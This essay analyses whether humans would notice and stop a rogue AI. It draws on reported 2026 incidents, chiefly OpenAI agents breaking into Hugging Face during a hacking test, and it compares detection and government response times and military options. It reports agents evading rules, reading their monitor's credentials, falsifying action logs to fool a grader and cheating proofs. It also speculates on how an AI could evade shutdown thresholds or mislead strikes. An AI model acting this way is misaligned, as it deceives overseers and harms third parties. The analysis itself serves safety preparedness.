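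Anthropic's own audits found that the suspicion of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering almost no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that test-awareness may be more common than the company believes.

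A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A company that dismisses such behaviour because the model thought nobody real was involved could overlook a genuine warning.

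A treacherous turn could fail because the AI would have to hide its goals well from the first moment it had any reason to, and an earlier, clumsier model with similar goals would probably give itself away. Testers do catch some behaviour of this kind. AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted, but when it tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Training such slips away may remove the goal or may only teach the model to be careful, and a clean result on the next test fits both explanations.

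### What OpenAI knew, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August lets readers compare what the agents did with what people knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to an internal OpenAI server meant to supply them with software. |
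| about 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload the server. Hacking tests resume on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
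| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Ninety-one days passed between the agents' first known file and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked another company. For about the first 36, nobody saw anything. By then at least one team had seen the agents break the rules and knew that they were agents, but the discovery took another 55 days because nobody with the authority to stop the work understood how serious the situation was.

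OpenAI's staff took the compromised server offline on 5 July, and over two days they cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. They dealt with the episode as damage to a server. The managers in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the agents had built themselves a message board, or what that implied. The agents had a new message board within days of the repair.

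The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might have sought the monitoring credentials first.

OpenAI then learned by accident that it was the attacker. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI took nine days to find every version of its models running on its machines. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

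Published accounts differ on several dates. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking from 9 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI dates the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face says that an agent was in its system about two and a half days before the main attack, so the two companies are probably counting from different events. Willison's timeline, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. The later written report gives 17 July, which is more likely to be right. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for a week. This is correct if counted from the end of the attack on 13 July, but OpenAI took nine days to find out if counted from the break-in on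 11 July.

Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 20 July, and the last recorded activity in its systems was on 13 July.

### What OpenAI disclosed later

The public learned about the earlier warnings in stages. OpenAI (2026) described the attack on 21 July as a security incident during model evaluation. In the Black Hat talk, it traced the trouble to early May. Three weeks later, the written report dated the first known file to April and revealed that staff had seen agents on the open internet in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also highlights the report's finding that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype.

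Another case came to light only because outsiders found it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in mid-June. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to the researchers who found the posts, OpenAI discovered the activity, and it fell sharply a day later. The company acknowledged the "wiki incident" only after the researchers had published, and said it was working out when and how to share such cases. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, but the posts were public. OpenAI apparently noticed and acted quickly, but hardly anyone else knew about the incident for more than two months.

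OpenAI did let outsiders examine the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, who received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Forlini reports that they counted 1,200 agents, which exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could deceive it, not to steal the test's answers, as is usually said. The agents could already produce answers, but not in the intended way. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring program, and one agent often assigned this work to others.

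That was deliberate concealment, although they aimed it at a scoring program rather than at security staff. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public has only the company's own account of the warnings missed in May and June.

### How this compares with human intruders

Companies are often slow to find human intruders as well. *M-Trends 2025*, the yearly report on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery in 2024. The median was 10 days when a company's own staff found the intruder and 26 when an outsider, such as the police, told them. In 57 per cent of cases, the company first learned of the break-in from an outsider.

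Hugging Face did well by this standard. It detected the attack and told the public within a week of 9 July, the earliest reported date of the attack. OpenAI's nine days were about average, though it had the advantage of owning the computers the agents ran on.

Mandiant's median leaves out every intruder that nobody found, so it makes detection look faster and more certain than it is. An intruder can also do a lot in 11 days. Willison notes that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines.

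A Google DeepMind experiment illustrates how fast a problem can spread among agents. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes how six researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could write to one another. Proofs that the grading program accepted went into a shared library for the other agents to study. The researchers had told the agents not to cheat. In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent, stuck on a harder problem, found a flaw that let it pass off an unproven conjecture as proved, and the others could see the trick in the library. Within 27 minutes, agents had used up the entire problem set.

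About 14 per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter audited the false proofs, boycotted the work or filed complaints, but the cheating carried on. In *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a forum post that quotes DeepMind's paper, skybrian adds that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

This was an accident in a maths experiment, not a security test, but it bears on both sides of the argument. An AI that makes a hundred copies of itself can't count on all of them to keep quiet, since even agents with identical weights disagreed about cheating. But AI informers are useful only if a person reads what they write. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That is much faster than several weeks, but an alert at the 30-minute mark would still have come three minutes too late for DeepMind's grader.

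### The case that someone would notice

The July attack also gives some reason for confidence. Hugging Face knew nothing about OpenAI's tests and had no access to the agents' reasoning, yet it found the intrusion, identified the attacker as an autonomous AI and published a warning. An AI that spreads beyond its developer's computers encounters many potential victims, each with its own means of detecting intrusions. If each of 20 organisations independently had a 20 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be about 99 per cent. The chance would be lower if they all used the same security software and the AI had learned to evade it.

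Self-improvement is hard to hide because it takes so much compute. A hundred thousand AI chips at about a kilowatt each draw 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 American homes. Renting them would cost roughly 6 to 10 million dollars a day at the prices Air and colleagues gave. If a rogue AI took over such a site, the site's owner would have missing capacity and angry customers. Rival states also watch one another's largest AI projects.

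But this protects people mainly against an AI that has already left its developer. The July agents ran on compute that OpenAI had given them for a test, not on a stolen data centre.

There have also been many public warnings. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. AISI disclosed its own incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, when its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) appeared, AISI had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing. People who have been through one such incident will probably recognise the next one sooner, but they may also get used to such incidents. Clark wonders whether agent escapes are "the new normal", and the people who decided on 27 June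 to let the test run continue seem to have already begun to see an agent's misbehaviour as normal.

### Whether "going rogue" is the right description

Some people object that all these incidents are poor evidence about rogue AI because no AI went rogue. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "was just completing a task". OpenAI said its models had acted without malice while trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious. On this view, the agents were badly supervised software, and words like "escape" and "rogue" make an engineering failure sound like deliberate rebellion.

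The objection is right about motive. OpenAI presents everything the agents did as a by-product of trying to pass tests, so it would be a mistake to cite July 2026 as a first attempt at takeover. But the argument doesn't require malice, and agents that break into a stranger's computers to improve a test score behave very much like an indifferent AI. They also fit the definition of "rogue" used here, which doesn't depend on motive.

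The milder description can also send an event to the wrong people. If staff file it under "cheating on a test" or "server outage", it goes to people whose job is to fix tests or servers. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now defining which kinds require escalation and who may order a shutdown.

### What the evidence does to each version

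The record of 2026 suggests that people would notice too late to stop an AI that needs only hours or days, as the strong version of the argument assumes. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to recognise its own agents, and a 30-minute alert helps only if someone acts on it at once. The case against the strong version therefore has to rest on how long an AI would take to find hardware, money and people to do its physical work. The July agents are no evidence that an AI can do all that in days. They obtained four private code repositories, many passwords and a better idea of how to fool a scoring program, though they weren't trying for more.

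There is now strong evidence for the weak version's claim that people would ignore warnings. Between late May and early July, OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, failed to act on at least two warnings and responded to a third only with repairs. But the weak version also assumes that people would keep failing to act for months or years, and OpenAI stopped all work with the prototype within five days of understanding what it had done. The agents had been easy to notice because they overloaded a server, left thousands of messages in readable text and attacked a company with a competent security team.

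An AI trying to stay unnoticed for a year would have to avoid all of that while its developers watched for the behaviour that surprised them in July. AISI's results suggest that models are getting better at this. Companies can compensate with closer monitoring, but it costs money and slows research. They will be most tempted to cut back after a long period without incidents, which a treacherous AI would also produce if it hid successfully.

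## How long governments take to respond

A company that finds a rogue AI on its own computers can switch it off without asking anyone. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents on its own, without a government order. Governments matter more when a company won't act, or when an AI has spread to other people's machines. Officials then have to hear about the problem, find its cause, agree on a remedy, establish that the law allows it, and get somebody to carry it out.

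Nobody has timed a government's response to a rogue AI, but other emergencies give some idea of how long each stage can take.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A report reaches the state | California's AI law | up to 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Investigators name the culprit | SolarWinds hack, 2020 | 23 days for a provisional answer, 123 for a formal one |
| Leaders decide | Grounding of US air traffic, 11 September 2001 | about an hour after the first crash |
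| The government gets legal authority | FBI clean-up of hacked email servers, 2021 | 38 days |
| People carry out the order | Grounding of US air traffic | about two and a half hours |

In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. US agencies called the hack "likely Russian" 23 days after it became public, and named the Russian intelligence service responsible 100 days later. In the Microsoft Exchange case, hackers left hidden ways into thousands of email servers, and many owners had not removed them. Thirty-eight days after Microsoft disclosed the attack, the FBI got a warrant to delete them from privately owned machines.

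The 15, 23 and 38 days add up to 76 days before anyone has decided anything, far longer than the 30 days the AI needed in the invented example at the start. But neither hack was an obvious emergency, some of these stages can overlap, and officials can move much faster when they see people dying.

On 11 September 2001, his first day running national air traffic operations, Ben Sliney ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. He had no plan and did not wait for permission. Controllers brought down about 4,500 planes. The order to shoot down hijacked aircraft went much worse. It reached the military's north-eastern air defence centre at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. Officers there did not pass it on to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Air traffic controllers land planes every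 day, which probably explains most of the difference. Shutting down data centres on government orders is an unfamiliar task, much more like shooting down hijacked aircraft.

### What companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines that vary by type of harm.

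The table compares these deadlines with two figures from earlier sections: an AI thinking speed fifty times that of humans, and the 11 hours it takes to copy a 5-terabyte model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Thinking time at 50× | Copies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, imminent danger to life | 50 days | 2 |
| 2 days | EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 100 days | 4 |
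| 72 hours | New York | 150 days | 6 |
| 5 days | EU code, serious security breaches, including an AI copying out its own weights | 250 days | 10 |
| 15 days | California, other critical incidents | 750 days | 32 |

Each copy would still need dozens of suitable chips, so the last column overstates how many copies could run. Even so, none of these deadlines is short enough for a state to interrupt a fast attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reports are more useful against an AI that needs months, because they could show officials a pattern across several companies.

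How quickly governments respond depends on companies having to report the early signs, and mostly they don't have to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to elicit the deception.

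An AI that copied its weights to a rented server and had not yet hurt anybody would therefore fall under these laws only if it had used deception and somebody could show that the risk of catastrophe had risen. The European code covers the same event without requiring proof of either. A developer that doesn't have to report has no deadline, so this difference in scope matters more to the argument about response time than whether the deadline is 3 days or 15.

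Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable, though they thought it might meet some parts of the definition. They wrote before METR's investigators found that the agents had tried to alter records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case for deception but does little to show that the attack met the part of the definition about catastrophe. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those meant to bring out the deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

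The laws place few requirements on models that companies use only internally. A California incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) describes these summaries as quarterly. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. An outside observer could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion even if every company obeyed the law.

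California's emergency office must review each incident report it receives and may pass it to the federal government, but has no deadline for doing so. A report has to include little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The state's first summary of these reports, with the companies' names removed, is due on 1 January 2027.

The July attack has made tougher rules more likely, at least in California. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants SB 53 strengthened to protect better against models that bypass internal security during development. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. In Washington, two members of Congress,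 one from each party, published a draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players act as a government facing a rogue AI. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere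 filled the rest.

The first turn opens after a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president, and the story then jumps forward a week. Intelligence now confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

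In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted forces ready to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could not prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so the players could not commit to their strongest options until they knew who had attacked.

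Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but they also had no plan for doing so. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown. With nothing better to use, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also realised that they would need help from foreign manufacturers, which make many of the robots. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would use to coordinate these efforts. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, since some of those machines might be needed to end the crisis.

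Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. But they were reacting to a script in which the agents were already far ahead. The script also set the week between turns, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. A week looks optimistic after SolarWinds, though an AI company that recognised its own model could cut it to hours. The exercises are better evidence of how a slow answer to one question can delay everything else.

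Smith and colleagues' players identified some "no-regret options", steps worth taking whoever was to blame: hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government that had agreed on these steps beforehand could take them on the first day. *T*(attribute) would then delay only the responses that depend on who the attacker is.

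Other exercises have found similar delays. A report carried by the Republic of Agora (2025) describes cyberattack wargames in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. One player wanted to "hurry up and wait". *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using a government-backed AI model. The culprits were human and the officials knew which model was involved, but they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the developer meant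 admitting that the state had backed the wrong product.

RAND published another exercise in its series, Cyber Surprise, in March 2026. Chan and colleagues want countries to use war games to rehearse an intelligence explosion, and they cite this exercise as one example of a war game.

### Deciding beforehand

Some institutions respond in minutes or less because they decided what to do long before the event. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Computers were doing much of the trading, far too fast for a committee to intervene. An automatic rule at a Chicago exchange paused trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

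Regulators responded by introducing pauses for individual shares and tightening the circuit breakers, the rules that halt the whole market. Since 2013, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 has stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. This happened four times in March 2020, once within about five minutes of the opening bell. Officials had already set the threshold after months of argument, so the halts did not have to wait for a decision.

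Nuclear launch procedures are fast for the same reason, but a person still makes the decision. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detecting it and briefing the president take up part of that time, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Planners have therefore prepared the options in advance, given the president sole authority to choose, and trained crews to launch land-based missiles within minutes of a valid order.

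Companies can delegate authority too. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US east coast, found a ransom note on a computer. A control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop, and all 5,500 miles of it were shut a little over an hour after the note was found. A government would probably have taken longer to order the shutdown. A data centre could give its night staff the same authority over AI workloads, and OpenAI is already working out who may order a shutdown.

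### The price of false alarms

The hackers had broken into Colonial's office computers, but the company found no sign that they had reached the systems that run the pipeline. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. The supervisor's decision to shut it was sensible given what was known at the time, but it did more visible damage than the hackers did.

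Nuclear warning systems have produced more frightening errors. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American system and showed a large Soviet attack. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, a human check that an automatic launch rule would have removed.

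Most alarms about rogue AI would be false, even with a good detector, because real escapes are rare. Suppose 20 large data centres each have a detector that gives a false alarm once in a thousand days, and that one real escape happens in ten years. There would be about 73 false alarms in that time. An official who treated every alarm as false would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time but would miss the real escape.

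The automatic action should be cheap and easy to undo. At the rental prices used earlier, an hour's pause at a site with 100,000 chips costs roughly 250,000 to 400,000 dollars. If such a site paused by mistake for an hour every week, it would lose about 0.6 per cent of its yearly capacity, which an AI company could tolerate. But a national internet shutdown should require a person's approval, because hospitals, payments and the response itself depend on the network.

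Badly chosen thresholds can also make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading when prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when they fell 7 per cent. As prices neared the limits, investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and regulators then suspended the rule. An AI that knows what triggers a shutdown could stay just below the threshold, or rush to act before people shut it down. It could also set off false alarms until managers grew tired of them and disabled the shutdown mechanism.

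### Whether governments have to lose

People can slow down an AI, start thinking about how to respond before it acts, and use AI to help them. If a government starts thinking only when the AI acts, pessimists may well be right that the government can't win against something that thinks fifty times faster than its officials.

AI could help most with the analytical stages. It can search logs, compare an attacker's code with known models and draft options for ministers within minutes. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to work out how to bring AI safely into policymaking. But the stages that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If a ten-day response contains six days of analysis and four of meetings, legal argument and travel, it would still take more than four days with the analysis done fifty times faster. The government's AI might also be a copy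 of the AI under investigation, or share its goals, so officials would want a model from a different developer and people able to check its main findings.

Preparation can shorten the remaining four days. Chan and colleagues ask governments to create and maintain emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, including loss of control, and to agree procedures with AI companies and data centre operators for pausing particular research workloads. They stress that these must be in place beforehand, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), an earlier RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, also recommends better protection of model weights, which would delay an escape and give emergency plans more time to work. IFP, an American think tank, proposes at least 84 million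 dollars a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which is little more than two weeks' rent on those 100,000 chips. It also wants the center to advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

An AI working on a company's network might read a plan stored there, and the July agents did read credentials for the tool that monitored them. Plans also go out of date. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate for full automation, AI systems would advance as much in the year after a plan was written as they would in a decade at today's rate.

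Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest slowing AI down by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. This would give people time to test each new generation and rehearse their response to it, and an AI would be less capable when it first acted without permission. More ordinary measures can also help, since slowing an AI tenfold is often easier than making a cabinet act ten times faster. If a cap on outgoing traffic means that copying out a large model takes 46 days, people have three times California's longest reporting deadline in which to respond.

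Limits on pace are harder to agree on than traffic caps. Companies have no agreed measure of capability, and each fears that its rivals will ignore the limit, so Chan and colleagues also want tools for verifying compliance. They warn that a government could abuse the power by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delay also holds back medical treatments and other benefits. Limits could still work, but these problems make them unlikely to be introduced in the middle of an emergency.

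Governments would probably lose today to the AI in the strong version of the argument, which needs only hours or days, unless the company it escaped from stopped it first. A government with a rehearsed plan has a good chance against an AI that needs months. Few of the measures the government needs are technically difficult, but most have to be in place before voters or companies see a reason to pay for them.

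The hardest part for any single government is stopping an AI on machines in other countries. In Palisade's test, an AI spread across four countries in under three hours. A presidential review group found in 2013 that formal requests from foreign governments for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs said a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help each side tell the other what it was seeing and ask it to switch machines off. Without an arrangement like that, a government has few quick ways to stop an AI running in another country besides a cyberattack or a military strike.

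## The objection that humans could just nuke it

A common reply to the argument is that humans could just nuke an AI that got out of hand. Few researchers defend the idea in that form, but it correctly assumes that an AI needs physical hardware to run.

An AI is software and runs only on physical machines. The machines for a leading model fill large buildings, use as much electricity as a town and turn all of it into heat. People own those buildings and the power lines that feed them. They also own about 12,000 nuclear warheads and far more ordinary bombs and missiles, while a newly escaped AI has no weapons. So even if officials notice late and argue for weeks, they can still destroy the hardware. Doing so could cause dreadful harm, but on this view humanity would survive even the worst case. Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for even the world's whole nuclear arsenal to cause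 human extinction, and a government that expected to lose control for good might think a few ruined cities the lesser evil.

People would only have to deprive the AI of the hardware it needs to beat them, not destroy every copy of it. The threat of a nuclear attack would also force the AI to stay hidden until it could survive one, and the longer it hid, the more chances people would have to find it.

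The milder form of the objection is "just turn it off". Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) replies that leading models already run in several data centres and that a rogue AI would copy itself to more. Nuking an AI, like switching it off, requires knowing where it is running. The advantage of force is that it can work when the owner of the machines refuses to cooperate or has lost control of the building.

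### What the objection assumes

For force to work, six things have to be true:

1. People know in time that they face a rogue AI.
2. They know where it is running.
3. They can reach every copy that matters.
4. They still control their weapons.
5. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts them.
6. It does not provoke a nuclear war.

More firepower helps people reach more copies of an AI, but it helps little with the other items on the list. A government with ten times as many warheads would not notice an AI any sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to recognise that the attackers of Hugging Face were its own agents, even though they were running on computers it controlled.

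People will probably keep control of their nuclear weapons, at least for now. A hacker would have to get past dedicated communication links and human launch crews. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an AI could avoid a strike without seizing any weapons if it could deceive the people who aim them. Officials would use computer logs and intelligence summaries to work out where the AI was running, and an AI that altered those records might get an air force to bomb the wrong data centre.

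The other assumptions depend heavily on how far the AI has spread.

### An AI in one data centre

Suppose an AI runs in a single data centre with 100,000 chips, people know which one, and no copy exists elsewhere. The operator can stop it in an afternoon. Staff should disconnect the network first, because a 5-terabyte model could be copied out over a 10-gigabit line in 67 minutes. Then they can cut the power and stop the backup generators, which would otherwise keep the site running for a day or two. If the operator refuses, or the AI has locked the staff out, the electricity company can disconnect the site from outside and police can block fuel deliveries. If that fails, an air force can bomb the substation, the generators and the cooling plant.

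A nuclear weapon would also stop the AI, but it would do enormous damage for no extra benefit. A 100-kiloton warhead knocks down most houses within about three kilometres. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres and more than 400,000 residents, and it is about 50 kilometres from the White House. Many of the biggest AI sites are in the United States, so the proposal may require an American president to bomb an American town.

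A power cut can be reversed, which matters because most alarms would be false. It also preserves the machines and their logs, which investigators would need to find out whether the AI had sent a copy of itself elsewhere. A bomb might destroy the only record of where the copy went.

Nuclear weapons have two advantages over ordinary ones. A long-range missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, whereas an ordinary strike at that distance may take a day or more to arrange. A nuclear weapon can also destroy some bunkers that ordinary bombs can't. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests that an AI with enough control could keep its old computing centres as decoys and build more powerful ones elsewhere, half in Antarctica and half under the most populated cities, where people would hesitate to drop nuclear bombs. But a buried data centre would still need perhaps 100 megawatts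 of electricity and have to get rid of the same amount of heat, so its cables and cooling outlets would have to come to the surface, where ordinary bombs could hit them. One in Antarctica would also need its own power station. An AI that could get such places built without anyone noticing would already have mostly defeated the human response.

The objection is right that people would defeat an AI in one known place, and they would hardly ever need a nuclear weapon to do it.

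### What happened to data centres attacked in 2026

Armies attacked data centres in two wars in 2026, opening what *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes as a new front. None of these attacks involved a rogue AI, but they show what ordinary weapons do to data centres and the software inside them.

At the start of March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran's revenge*, that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The disruption stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at Amazon had caused outages around the world. Mike Chapple, an IT specialist at the University of Notre Dame, explained that Amazon sets up its services so that losing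 one data centre hardly matters, because others nearby take over. Losing several in the same area at once is more serious, since the rest may not have enough capacity.

Customers recovered by moving their services elsewhere. The strikes had knocked the business news site EnterpriseAM offline, and it switched to another Amazon region and restored its missing data from its own computers. The taxi app Careem and the delivery app Talabat also came back. The data centers themselves did much worse. Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted on 30 April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September, Amazon gave up on one of its three UAE zones and said it could not restore data that customers had kept only there, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its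 Bahrain region was effectively offline.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within a few days. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the strikes completely halted the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir and partly halted the one in Kaluga. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that people could not access their money, diabetics had trouble with glucose monitoring services, and users in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 per cent of its usual level.

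The software returned much faster than the hardware. Search, maps, taxis and mail were coming back on the day of the third strike, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports that Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October. Experts thought that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the permanent loss at 2.84 per cent of the data in Yandex's cloud, or roughly 100,000 terabytes, all of it belonging to customers with no backup on the platform.

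A rogue AI would be in the same position as the customers who had backups. The lost data would fill 20,000 five-terabyte drives, but a 5-terabyte model needs only one surviving drive. A strike can therefore deprive an AI of computing capacity for months without destroying it. However, Yandex's engineers worked day and night to restore its services, and a rogue AI could not expect such help unless it had deceived someone into giving it.

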